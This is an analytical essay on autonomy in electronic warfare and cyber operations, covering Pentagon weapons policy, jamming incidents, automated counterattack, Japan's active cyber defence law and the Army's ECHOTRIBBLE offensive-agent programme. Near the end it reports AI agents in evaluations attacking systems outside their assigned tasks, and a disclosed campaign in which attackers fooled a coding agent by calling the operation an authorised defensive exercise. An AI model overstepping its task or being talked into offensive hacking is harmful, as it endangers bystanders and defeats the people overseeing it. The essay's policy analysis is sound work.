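Route Fifty's *DOD issues electronic-warfare doctrine* (2007) quotes an American military definition of electronic attack as "a form of fires", the military term for using weapons on a target. The definition includes antiradiation weapons, which home in on a radar's transmissions, so some electronic attack is lethal. The Israeli Harpy drone detects and identifies radars much as a jammer does, but then destroys them, and it has been able to do this by itself since the early 1990s. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

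The Department of Defense's 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 exempted autonomous weapons from senior review if they applied non-lethal, non-kinetic force, "such as some forms of electronic attack", against equipment. The 2023 version keeps the exemption but omits the words about electronic attack. The omission may mean very little, since an official in the department's own report on the new version called that version "a clarification, not a major change".

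But the omission makes a cross-reference in the 2023 exemption harder to interpret. The exemption applies to force used "in accordance with" a separate policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). That policy covers weapons designed mainly to disable people or equipment immediately while minimising deaths and lasting damage. It explicitly excludes jamming, electromagnetic deception and radio-frequency countermeasures.

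The Department of Defense's 2012 directive was probably meant to exempt autonomous jammers because they apply non-lethal force to equipment, with the policy on non-lethal weapons adding no further conditions. On a narrower reading, the exemption applies only to weapons that policy covers, which would exclude autonomous jammers. But a later amended copy of the directive cites the same policy and still names electronic attack, so whoever updated the reference evidently didn't think the policy ruled jammers out.

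The choice of reading matters most for offensive jamming. A radio that changes its own frequency is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. A jammer that protects a crewed aircraft from a missile could skip senior review under the exemption for supervised defensive systems. A jammer that chooses which radars to suppress for a raid could qualify only for the non-lethal exemption, which requires neither a supervising operator nor a defensive purpose. On the broad reading, the Pentagon treats defensive and offensive autonomous jamming the same way, while on the narrow reading it separates them roughly as Tousley, the DARPA official who wanted autonomy only for defence, would have.

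The revision that the White House ordered in June 2026 could settle this by restoring the missing words. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the revision's purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. When the directive changes, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days and explain the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

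### How mild and temporary jamming is

The Department of Defense's policy on non-lethal weapons defines a reversible effect as the ability to return a target to "its pre-engagement functionality", usually measured by the time and effort recovery takes. Jamming easily qualifies, because a radar normally recovers as soon as the jammer stops. The definition covers only the target, but other people may be using the same frequencies.

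In January 2007, two US Navy ships in San Diego harbour jammed radio signals during a training exercise on lost communications and unintentionally blocked GPS signals across much of the city. Air traffic controllers had trouble tracking incoming aircraft, a naval hospital's emergency pagers stopped working, the harbour's traffic system failed, and mobile phones and cash machines went out of service. The disruption lasted about two hours, but finding the cause took three days. Nobody seems to have died, but even this temporary jamming might have kept a doctor from reaching a patient in time. The case also weakens the idea that an operator can always step in, since the crews didn't know they were causing harm.

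Satellite navigation is especially easy to disrupt because its signals are faint by the time they reach the ground. In April 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month after GPS interference forced two aircraft to turn back. The airport's approach procedures depended on GPS, and Finnair resumed flights once there was an alternative.

In a worse case, on 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines plane approached Grozny in southern Russia during a Ukrainian drone attack. The crew reported losing GPS and could not land. Air-defence fire then damaged the plane, which crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near it. The missiles caused the crash, but the GPS interference made the crew's situation harder.

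Unintended radio interference can also endanger friendly forces, as it did before the Patriot attack on an American F-18. An automatic jammer that reacts to every unfamiliar signal could blind a friendly radar, especially when allies operate close together with equipment that isn't in each other's libraries.

Jamming also reveals the jammer. The radar's pulse has to travel to the aircraft and back, and only a little of it returns, whereas the jamming travels one way. For an aircraft that jams the radar tracking it, the ratio of jamming to echo at the radar is

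J/S = 4πR²P<sub>J</sub> ÷ (P<sub>R</sub>σ).

R is the distance, P<sub>J</sub> and P<sub>R</sub> are the effective power of the jammer and the radar after their antennas concentrate it, and σ is the area of the aircraft as the radar detects it. With illustrative values of 1,000 watts for the jammer, a billion watts for the radar, 10 square metres for the aircraft and 30 km for the distance, the jamming arrives about 1,100 times as strong as the echo. A small jammer can therefore defeat a large radar, although the radar can recover some of the difference by combining many pulses. Because the jamming is so strong, it gives away the aircraft's direction even when it hides the distance, and some missiles can home in on the jamming. A machine that starts transmitting by itself can therefore endanger the crew of an aircraft that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

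An opponent can exploit automation as well. A cheap decoy that imitates a radar could lead a jammer to transmit and reveal itself. A radar crew could also trick a jammer that learns into relying on a useless countermeasure, by returning to searching as if the countermeasure had worked. The crew would save its real response for a raid.

### Jamming and the autonomy of other weapons

Jamming affects human control of other weapons too, because it can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. DARPA told developers in its CODE drone programme to expect to send at most 50 kilobits a second back to the commander. Scharre told Atherton that this might allow a low-resolution snapshot every other second. That might be enough to supervise the drones but not to pilot them.

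Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can operate without radio control. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can operate despite jamming and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. In June 2025, Ukrainian operators attacked Russian airfields with drones that could continue after losing their signal, though people had already chosen the final groups of targets. Horowitz cites electronic warfare's effect on remotely piloted systems as one reason that weapons with more autonomy are necessary.

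Jamming an enemy's drones may save lives today, but it may also encourage the enemy to build drones that can operate without a communications link. This is not a reason to stop jamming, but the effect is lasting, even though officials usually defend jamming as a temporary measure.

In 2012, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets by themselves if they lost communications. Its 2023 rules do not repeat this requirement, but they keep the general limit on semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon approved as autonomous, however, may keep choosing targets after it loses communications. The 2023 rules also list jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure that developers must prepare for.

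### Whether the acceptance carries over to cyberspace

Work treats "autonomous cognitive cyber and electronic warfare tools" as a single group, and Atherton makes a similar comparison, noting that machines let one Pentagon agency process more than a billion defensive cyber operations. The comparison is sound inside a military's own networks because software that blocks a hostile connection, like a radio that changes frequency, mainly affects its owner and can quickly reverse a mistake.

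The comparison with electronic warfare is weaker for cyber actions on other people's systems, partly because their reach is harder to predict. In open space, a signal arrives with a hundredth of the power at ten times the distance, and hills and the horizon block much of what remains, so planners can estimate which area a jammer will affect. The San Diego crews misjudged that area, but their mistake still affected only one region. Malicious code spreads through connections, and a program that copies itself can reach another continent as easily as the next building.

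Jamming also differs from many cyber operations in how long its effects last. Cutting a jammer's power ends its direct effect, so a person on the loop can stop it, provided somebody notices the problem. Switching off a piece of software does not restore the files it has deleted. Some cyber operations are closer to jamming, such as flooding an enemy headquarters' website with traffic, because the site recovers when the flood stops. The case for automatic jamming extends more easily to these operations than to breaking into a server.

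Targets are also easier to identify in electronic warfare than in cyber operations. During a war, a radar tracking an aircraft over enemy territory probably belongs to the enemy, and its direction is known, whereas a server sending malicious traffic may have been hijacked. Testing is easier too, since engineers can replay recorded radar signals to a jammer thousands of times on a test range. For a cyber operation, they can build a copy of the foreign network, but they can't be sure it matches the real one.

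Automatic jammers must also meet the requirements on testing and human judgment in Directive 3000.09, which exempts cyber weapons. An official who cites jamming as a precedent for autonomous cyber weapons should therefore want those weapons to meet at least the same requirements.

The distinction may become harder to maintain as armed forces merge cyber and electronic warfare. Britain has put its cyber and electromagnetic capabilities under one command, now called the Defence Cyber and EM Force. Carolyn Swinney, a serving Royal Air Force officer, argues in the volume edited by MacColl and colleagues that the main difficulty is cultural rather than technical, and that Britain needs a "warfighting culture" in this field. A shared culture could help jammer crews and network specialists plan together, but a commander used to leaving a jammer in automatic mode would still need different rules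 for software that enters someone else's network.

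## Automated counterattack on an attacker's systems

In an automated counterattack, also called automated hacking back, a machine decides to strike the apparent source of an attack. The counterattack always hits a network that the defender doesn't own. Tousley, who wanted autonomy only for defence, seems to have ruled out such counterattacks, while Work would allow them. When Scharre wrote *Army of None*, he knew of no public example, though he added that it is hard to be certain something has not happened in cyberspace.

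Some counterattacks only gather information about the attacker, and others shut down the computers the attack comes from. At the naval base, the second kind would mean breaking into the rented server and deleting the intruder's files.

### What the machine would have to decide

An officer who orders a counterattack has to make six decisions. Software acting alone would have to make them too, perhaps within seconds.

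| Decision | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Trace the attack to a machine | The last machine the defender can see is only a relay |
| Attribute it to a person or state | The attacker has imitated someone else |
| Choose an effect | The strike does more damage than stopping the attack requires, or fails to stop it |
| Judge the side effects | People depend on the target for something else |
| Act | The code behaves differently on the real target than in testing, or spreads |
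| Stop | The software takes leftover damage for a continuing attack, or never receives the order to stop |

Small error rates add up over six decisions. If the software gets each one right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is

0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.53.

The software would need to be right about 98% of the time at each step to be right 90% of the time overall. These figures are invented, and real errors would probably cluster, which would make the overall result somewhat better. But an attacker who knows about the software will target the decision it makes worst.

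Many attackers work through hijacked "zombie" computers without their owners' knowledge, so striking back tends to involve third parties. Software designed only to stop the attack could skip tracing the attacker, because deleting a malicious program works whoever installed it. But it would then be acting against a machine whose owner is unknown, which makes the side effects very hard to judge.

### Work's aircraft and the circuit breaker

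Work gave Scharre an example of how a counterattack could go wrong. A machine strikes back and disables something like an industrial control system or an aircraft, and the aircraft crashes. People had decided only that they were under attack and would counterattack, without making "a determination that we were going to shoot down that airplane".

Work did not explain how the strike would reach the aircraft, but one can imagine an indirect route. An attacker hijacks a computer at a company that supplies data to an airport and uses it to attack a military base. The base's software correctly traces the attack to that computer and disables it, and a crew landing in bad weather loses data it was relying on. The software did what the commander approved, which was to disable any machine attacking the base. The mistake was in judging the side effects, and the commander had no particular reason to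 think about aircraft when approving the rule.

Horowitz would say the commander exercised human judgment by authorising the system. That is true in a sense, but the commander judged a type of action without knowing its possible consequences. A captain who switches Aegis to automatic at least knows what a mistake would look like, and can check the radar for airliners first.

The country that lost the aircraft might not care that the crash was unintended. *Army of None* asks whether the United States would have held back from war if Japan had blamed Pearl Harbor on a single rogue admiral, and it's hard to imagine that it would have.

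Work still thought the risk was manageable, with a person as the "ultimate circuit breaker". Similarly, he said that if a drone swarm behaved unexpectedly, people "would just shut it down".

Scharre's first objection was that the machine may not respond. It may be out of contact, or the fault that makes it malfunction may also stop it from accepting the command. An Aegis crew can cut the power by hand, but a software switch can have bugs or be hacked. His second objection was that a person may be too slow. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers to halt sudden crashes because people can't step in fast enough. In an exchange of automated cyberattacks, Scharre thought, human oversight would be "merely the illusion of safety", and war has no authority that can halt both sides the way a stock market can halt trading.

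The point about the referee is right, but a country doesn't need one to halt its own side. It could let the software strike once, then require a person's approval before it strikes again. The enemy might keep attacking during the pause, but the base's internal defences would still be working. This limit would make a runaway exchange much less likely, but it would not protect Work's aircraft, which the first strike brings down. To prevent that, someone must examine the target beforehand, or the software must be unable to do anything drastic to it.

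### Carrying out a decision and making one

Governments have already used automation to act on large numbers of other people's computers. In April 2011 the FBI took control of the servers behind Coreflood, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that criminals used to steal banking details. Infected computers regularly contacted those servers for instructions. With a court's permission, the FBI replaced them with its own servers, which automatically sent infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the malicious program.

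*Army of None* treats the Coreflood operation as automation carrying out a human decision, which it considers very different from letting a machine decide whether to hack back. The difference is real, even though agents didn't approve each computer and the servers answered whichever infected machines called in. Software that picks its targets this way looks fairly autonomous by the standards of Directive 3000.09. Coreflood was acceptable because the servers only had to recognise a computer that was asking for instructions, and people had settled nearly everything else. They had studied the malicious program, knew what the stop command would do to it, limited the operation to one country and persuaded a judge to allow it.

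The Japanese blogger Jxck (2026), in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, describes a later American operation that a court had also approved in advance. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had infected old routers and used them as a botnet. American officials entered the routers remotely and deleted the malicious program. The routers belonged to ordinary people and businesses, so without legal authority this would have looked much like the hackers' own intrusion.

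The best-known claim that a government wanted software to decide when to counterattack concerns MonsterMind, an alleged programme of the US National Security Agency. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, described it to the journalist James Bamford for an article in *Wired* in August 2014. He said the software would look for the beginnings of foreign cyberattacks in internet traffic, block them and counterattack without human involvement. He objected that attackers can fake an attack's origin. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might strike a Russian hospital in response. He also thought the system would have to inspect practically all the traffic entering the country.

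The agency declined to comment. Snowden was in a position to learn about such a programme, but his account remains an allegation. No public document seems to show whether the agency finished MonsterMind or ever let it strike, so it would be unwise to treat it as a precedent. Snowden's hospital example is still a good one, because it depends only on the fact that attackers can disguise themselves.

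### The law on striking back

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its software does in other countries much as it is for what its officers do there. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), published by the Australian Army, treats autonomous software as a tool whose operators exercise control before they activate it. A state can lawfully use such software where the effects stay within its own territory. Effects in another state may amount to an unlawful use of force, a forbidden intervention in that state's affairs or a violation of its sovereignty, depending mainly on how serious they are.

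Haataja finds automatic hacking back harder to make lawful than planned offence. Planners of an offensive cyber operation generally know what effects to expect and can design the software to stay within the law. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had safeguards to limit its effects on other computers. Lawyers can also examine the plan before anyone launches it, although a peacetime attack may still have no legal basis. In an automatic counterattack, software would have to make complicated legal and factual assessments about a target nobody had chosen, and a wrong assessment could cause unintended harm or escalate a conflict. This weakens the case for accepting autonomy whenever the purpose is defensive.

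The best-known guide to the rules is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), written by experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. It is influential but does not bind governments. A state that wants to break into a foreign server would normally rely on one of three justifications.

The first is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop violating its obligations. The other state must be responsible for the attack, for example because its intelligence service carried it out or it directed the hackers. The response must be proportionate and end when the violation ends. Before acting, the injured state should normally demand that the other state stop, though it can skip this in urgent cases. If it blames the wrong state, its intrusion is unlawful even if the mistake was sincere.

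Software may trace an attack to a server in seconds, but the server's location doesn't show whether a government directed the people using it. That evidence usually comes from weeks or months of intelligence work. The law on countermeasures also excuses only acts against the state responsible. If Russian hackers attack the naval base through a hijacked computer in a French hospital, the United States can't justify disabling that computer as a countermeasure against Russia. France might bear some responsibility if it knew about the hijacking and did nothing, but software has no good way to find out what the French government knew, and governments disagree about how far the duty to act goes.

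A state can plead necessity without attributing the attack to anyone. But the plea applies only when an essential interest faces grave and imminent danger, the action is the only way to protect it, and the action does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The second condition rules out most automatic counterattacks, since a base that can isolate its own computers usually has another way to protect that interest. Better internal defences therefore weaken both the legal and the practical case for striking back.

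Self-defence permits force only against an armed attack. A cyber operation qualifies only if its effects are comparable to those of a serious physical attack, so stealing a password and encrypting a few servers would fall far below that threshold. *Cyberspace and Instability* (Chesney, Shires and Smeets, 2023) describes an academic consensus that states mainly conduct cyber operations below it.

Work's position is strongest once a war has begun. A commander can then attack the enemy's military computers without first proving that an attack came from them, subject to the rules that protect civilians. Military lawyers could review a list of enemy servers in advance, and the software could strike them when needed. But that would be an ordinary target list, and software limited to it would not choose whom to counterattack. The list would also not include a server that the enemy had hijacked in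 a neutral country.

Governments have left much of this to general principles. Haataja notes that states usually don't have public policies on autonomous cyber capabilities, and that an American commission on AI recommended that the United States write one on AI in cyber operations.

### Japan's approval step

Japan has recently set out in law who may strike back and who must approve. One of two acts that parliament passed on 16 May 2025 gave the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, the power to enter and neutralise computers used in serious cyberattacks. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), an independent oversight commission began work on 1 April 2026 and the power took effect on 1 October. The company also reports that a related power to collect communications data will start by 23 November 2027. Until it does, officials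 must choose targets without one of the sources of evidence the law was meant to provide.

*Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*, an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, explains the procedure in Japan's bill. The head of the national police designates qualified officers. When they detect a suspected attack and need to act immediately to prevent serious harm, they may enter the computer used in it, identify the malicious program and neutralise it. They need the commission's approval first, except in an emergency, when they may notify it afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister beforehand if the computer is abroad. That will be common, since 99.4% of the attack traffic Japanese agencies observed came from overseas addresses, according to Recorded Future.

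The prime minister may order the Self-Defense Forces to respond to a sophisticated foreign attack on the government or critical infrastructure. This requires approval from the commission and the body that supervises the police, again except in emergencies. Jxck describes the military route as exceptional, with the police normally in charge even when the server is abroad. The police power belongs to the same part of Japanese law that lets an officer, without a warrant, take a knife from someone who is threatening people.

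Not all Japanese officials regard this as defensive in spirit. On the day the power took effect, テレ朝NEWS's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quoted a senior member of the government who described it as attacking first and compared it to the ability to strike enemy bases. The same operation would probably count as a response action under American doctrine.

Japanese law leaves the decision to counterattack to people, but the government plans to help them make it faster. Newtalk新聞's *日本擬擴大自衛隊職權 平時也能用AI防基礎設施網攻* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says the Self-Defense Forces will use AI to gather intelligence and assess the risk of attack. If they find a serious threat, they can neutralise its source, provided the matter is grave and urgent and there is no other way to deal with it. These conditions closely resemble those for a plea of necessity.

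Yuichiro Tamaki, leader of Japan's opposition Democratic Party for the People, said on 27 October 2026 that the country's active cyber defence system might already be obsolete. He admitted that he had not considered the most advanced AI when his party proposed its own bill in 2024. He said that AI now both attacks and defends very fast, and that the law does not account for this. He did not ask for machines to strike without approval. As 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026) reports, he proposed letting defenders use AI without its usual safety restrictions under set conditions, and warned that careless use of such AI could lead to new crimes.

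On 6 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the minister for cybersecurity to study amending the law. She also wanted infrastructure companies to report attacks within hours if possible, according to 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026). If the first report takes hours, waiting for the commission may not be the main delay.

The emergency exception matters more for machine decisions. If attacks come at machine speed, officers could describe nearly all of them as emergencies, and the commission would mostly review operations after the fact. An officer would still make each decision and have to defend it. Letting software conduct operations alone would probably require an amendment, because the law gives that power to designated people. Jxck says the authorities do not announce individual operations, so outsiders may not learn how often officers use the exception.

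### Whether a machine exchange would escalate

The main fear about automated counterattack is that two such systems will fight each other. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, warned the United Nations in 2015 that autonomous cyber weapons "could automatically escalate a conflict". Scharre calls the result a flash cyberwar, after the flash crashes in which trading programs have made share prices plunge within minutes. He thinks a flash war with physical weapons is unlikely, because missiles and submarines take time to move and people could see what was happening.

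A simple model shows what such an exchange would depend on. Let r be the number of machines each side disables for every machine it has just lost. If the exchange starts with one machine, the nth reply disables r<sup>n</sup> machines. With r = 0.8 the replies shrink, and the whole exchange disables

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 machines.

Two cautious systems would therefore soon stop. But if each overcounts its losses by half, perhaps because it includes computers that its own side isolated as a precaution, r is effectively 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The replies then grow, even though both sides could sincerely believe that they are responding with restraint. The twentieth reply disables about 38 machines and the fortieth about 1,500. At one reply a second, the fortieth comes after 40 seconds, while the officer on watch is still reading the first alert.

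Past cyber conflicts have escalated much less than this. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine and cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion. The United States and its allies publicly blamed Russia about eight months later and then imposed sanctions. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike at the last moment, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The cyber operation seems to have been a substitute for escalation. Governments can also ignore a cyberattack, or answer it secretly, more easily than they can ignore a bombing.

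Jason Healey and Robert Jervis describe an "escalation inversion" in their chapter of the volume edited by Chesney and colleagues. They accept that cyber operations mostly relieve pressure in ordinary times, but think the same operations could increase it in an acute crisis, when each side expects war and has reason to move first. No crisis between major powers has yet tested this.

The record of restraint is good evidence about human decisions but much weaker evidence about automated ones, because it comes from officials who took days or months to decide whether to respond at all. The United States spent eight months considering its reply to NotPetya, and an automated counterattack would have left no time for that.

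### The need for access beforehand

Most serious cyber operations need preparation, which is a better reason to doubt the flash cyberwar. To disable a well-protected computer, an attacker must usually find a flaw in it, get in and learn how it works, often months in advance. Unlike a missile, which can hit a building nobody has visited, an automated counterattack generally won't work against a system its operators have never accessed.

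If this holds, the model above breaks down early, because each side runs out of targets it can reach. People would also have made some decisions beforehand, including which systems to enter and what to do there. But preparing the cyber battlefield could escalate a crisis, a risk that Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham examine for the United States and China in another chapter of the volume. A government that discovers an intruder in its power grid during a crisis can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or about to attack. Automated counterattack would give armed forces a reason to keep more of these footholds, since the software could use only existing ones.

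Some counterattacks need little or no access to the attacker's systems. Anyone can flood a server with traffic from outside, which the SPF article lists among the measures Japan might take. A defender can also hide an attack in something the attacker might take. David Brumley, whose team won a 2016 DARPA contest for automated hacking systems, told Scharre about a tool that hid an attack inside a working software patch. The patch was harmless to its users, but it would attack anyone who took it apart with a particular hacking tool. That might reach the attacker's own computer rather than just a relay, but it would also hit an innocent researcher who examined the patch the same way.

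Hijacked computers are a more worrying exception. Attackers often choose them because they are old and badly protected, as the Volt Typhoon routers were, so the defender can get into them too. The attacker's own machines are likely to be better guarded. The need for access makes a large exchange less likely, but it also means that a counterattack limited to what it can quickly reach will tend to hit bystanders.

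The argument from access is weaker when AI can find flaws quickly. In 2016 the systems in Brumley's contest worked only on an operating system that DARPA had created for it, and Brumley rated his own system at about the level of a recent graduate. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, said that predicting when software would write new code to achieve a goal was like predicting when time travel would be invented. Language models now write such code routinely. Auto Exploit, the Israeli researchers' system, needed as little as 15 minutes to turn a published flaw into a working attack. Preparation that once took months can take less than an hour, at least where the target has a known flaw that nobody has fixed.

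After finding a way into a machine, the software would still have to learn what else the machine does, which may take longer than breaking in. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws, so the openings may also close sooner. An AI that can prepare a counterattack in fifteen minutes makes the strike possible, but a machine doesn't have to approve it. That is enough time to telephone an officer, who could review the target while the software is still working on the way in.

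That argument gets weaker as the time shrinks, and it doesn't cover attacks that the software has prepared in advance. An armed force could have AI search continuously for flaws and keep thousands of working attacks ready to use within a second. It would then have the access that has so far been scarce, but no person would have examined most of the systems it could reach.

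## Autonomous offensive agents

The makers of Stuxnet, by contrast, had examined their target closely. Stuxnet sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts think the United States and Israel built it, though neither has admitted it. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so someone had to carry Stuxnet in, probably on a USB stick, and nobody could direct it after that. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) calls Stuxnet an autonomous cyber capability because it manipulated data at the plant without real-time instructions, and says it was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon.

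Yet Stuxnet had very little to decide. It searched for particular industrial controllers running motors at the speeds centrifuges use, and it did no deliberate damage elsewhere. An infected USB stick passed it to at most three computers, and its makers set it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. These limits confined the damage much better than the spread, and Stuxnet still reached about 100,000 computers, more than half of them in Iran.

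An AI agent is given a goal and works out how to reach it. Ordered to disable the computers that schedule an enemy's fuel trains, it might explore the network, fail at one way in and try another that nobody had considered. Stuxnet's makers could specify in advance everything it would do at Natanz, but an agent's operators can specify only its goal and its limits. Because the agent can adapt, it is more useful against a network that nobody has mapped or that the enemy has recently changed. If Iran had switched to a different controller, Stuxnet would have done nothing, which is a fairly safe way for a weapon to fail. An agent that looks for alternatives lacks that safeguard.

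### ECHOTRIBBLE

On 19 October 2026 Biddle reported in The Intercept, from documents the outlet had obtained, that US Army Cyber Command was developing autonomous agents to move through adversaries' computer systems and "neutralize" targets. A question-and-answer document for contractors describes the programme, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, as "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog's summary of the report. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting something from it. The Army could give the agents some initial "predefined triggers" that determine what and where to attack, but the agents would have to work with "minimal human oversight".

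Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found the requirement for minimal human oversight on the public website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the programme with the command's technology centre. The offensive focus and the triggers are known only from the leaked documents that The Intercept obtained, which Stanciuc had not seen.

The programme is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and an assessment team heard five of them in early October and picked one on 8 October. The centre has not named the winning company, and the contract had not yet been awarded in mid-October. According to slides from a June event, a prototype was due around 23 November, after roughly six months of work. That looks optimistic given how late the company was chosen, and no public source seems to confirm that a prototype existed by early December. The safeguards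 are also unknown. Biddle asked the command how it would keep the software from causing inadvertent damage, and the command did not respond.

How much the agent decides depends on its trigger. The trigger might specify one server in an air-defence headquarters, in which case people have chosen the target. Or it might cover any computer that helps to run an air defence, leaving the agent to decide which computers fit.

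The Army also wants the agents to report back as little as possible, so that the enemy doesn't notice them. This is sensible for a covert tool, but it gives a supervisor little information to act on. A person who learns what an agent has done only after it finishes is out of the loop, whatever the Army calls the arrangement.

### The command's public assurances

Eubank's assurance that all the command's work with agents had a human in the loop was published on the same day as Biddle's report. The two don't strictly conflict, because Eubank was describing agents already in use and ECHOTRIBBLE was still a plan. But Eubank presented the current limits as temporary. In DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, he said the command turns human experience of defending and attacking networks into guardrails, then asks how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over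 time". In its own roadmap, begun in 2023, the command had foreseen "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033", according to the U.S. Army. The plan for ECHOTRIBBLE appears to call for more autonomy than that, seven years sooner.

US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters above the Army's command, has made a firmer promise. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, is responsible for bringing AI into offensive and defensive operations. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Novotny said, "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He thought existing military rules were enough to protect civilians. If they trained a model to hack an entire country, he said, the command would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand and would check that the model followed its instructions.

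Novotny's promise is hard to reconcile with minimal oversight unless the person who launches the agent counts as being in the loop, much as Work counted a commander who had set limits on a missile defence. Novotny's other assurance is only partly convincing. A list of hospitals would protect their own networks, but a hospital may keep its patient records in a rented data centre that also serves the enemy's army.

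### Three criticisms

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told The Intercept that building autonomous systems with a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous", given the known failures of current AI. His opposition is unsurprising because he founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but evidence supports this particular worry. In 2026 evaluations, AI agents attacked systems outside their assigned tasks. An agent built for offence would have permission to attack something, so its safety would depend almost entirely on whether it kept to the right target.

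Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant and used to work on cybersecurity for Microsoft and the US government, accepted that an agent might well hit its target but asked "what path will it take?" If an adversary were controlling its operations from a hijacked American water utility, the agent might take down the utility to reach the adversary. He added that many organisations, including infrastructure operators, small businesses and law firms, have no security specialist on staff, and worried that attacks would hit them as targets or as bystanders.

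Approving the target doesn't solve Anderson's problem. Suppose an agent passes through 50 machines and has a 1% chance of disrupting each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that it disrupts at least one machine is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39.

The figures are invented, and most disruptions would be minor. But an agent that is very unlikely to break any one machine can still be fairly likely to break at least one across many machines, and its operators may not know what the broken machine was for.

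William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, thinks publicly available AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. Without that judgment, an agent may pursue its goal in a way its operators never intended, particularly if the software around the model is badly built. Today's models contain a great deal of information about hospitals and water supplies, so the weakness is probably less a lack of knowledge than a failure to apply it during a task. Marcellino's point about the surrounding software is the most useful to the Army, because its engineers can build that software to block an agent from using certain tools, whatever the model outputs.

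### The case for offensive agents

Supporters of these systems can point to networks where a human operator is of little use, such as one with no outside link or one whose automated defences close an opening within seconds. In a closely watched network, an agent could ask for instructions, but the message might reveal its presence. ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements refer to "contested, air-gapped, or cloud-native systems", and a human operator would struggle in at least the first two.

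Lost communications are a good reason to let software act without a person, but not to let it choose the target. Stuxnet had no contact with its makers and still attacked only what they had chosen. Fast defences justify somewhat more freedom, because an agent that meets an obstacle has to change its route at once, but people could still choose the target in advance. An agent needs to choose targets only when people can't identify them beforehand, which is also when a mistake is most likely.

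A possible shortage of skilled operators is another argument for autonomy. Lori Reynolds, a retired general who led the US Marine Corps' cyber force, expects AI to strain American cyber strategy, which has relied on constantly confronting a small number of sophisticated adversaries. If AI makes many more attackers dangerous, there will not be enough skilled operators to confront them all. This is a good reason to let agents do most of the work, such as searching networks and preparing tools, but people could still approve the attacks, since there would be far fewer attacks than other tasks.

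Few officials openly argue for removing the operator. The clearest example is still DW, the British official who wants autonomous tools that attack within limits set by planners. American officials tend to call for AI in offensive operations without saying which decisions it should make. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that in March 2026 the White House promised to adopt agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI adoption. Novotny has said that the military's purpose, at some scale, is to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". That is an argument for accepting risk, but not for any particular degree of autonomy.

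Policy has not kept up with these ambitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* cites a Pentagon information centre that knew of no official American guidance specifically on AI agents. Meanwhile, The BYTE, a military cyber magazine, describes the government as already deploying AI in "even offensive cyber".

### The campaign of November 2025

Other governments publish even less about their programmes, so the best evidence comes from detected operations. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware, probably from Russian military intelligence, that used a language model to write its commands. The malware's makers had already decided what the commands should do, so the model supplied only the wording.

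A campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 went much further. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards of its programming agent, Claude Code, and used it against about thirty organisations. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, the group deceived the model by presenting the operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of scouting networks, finding flaws, exploiting them and collecting passwords.

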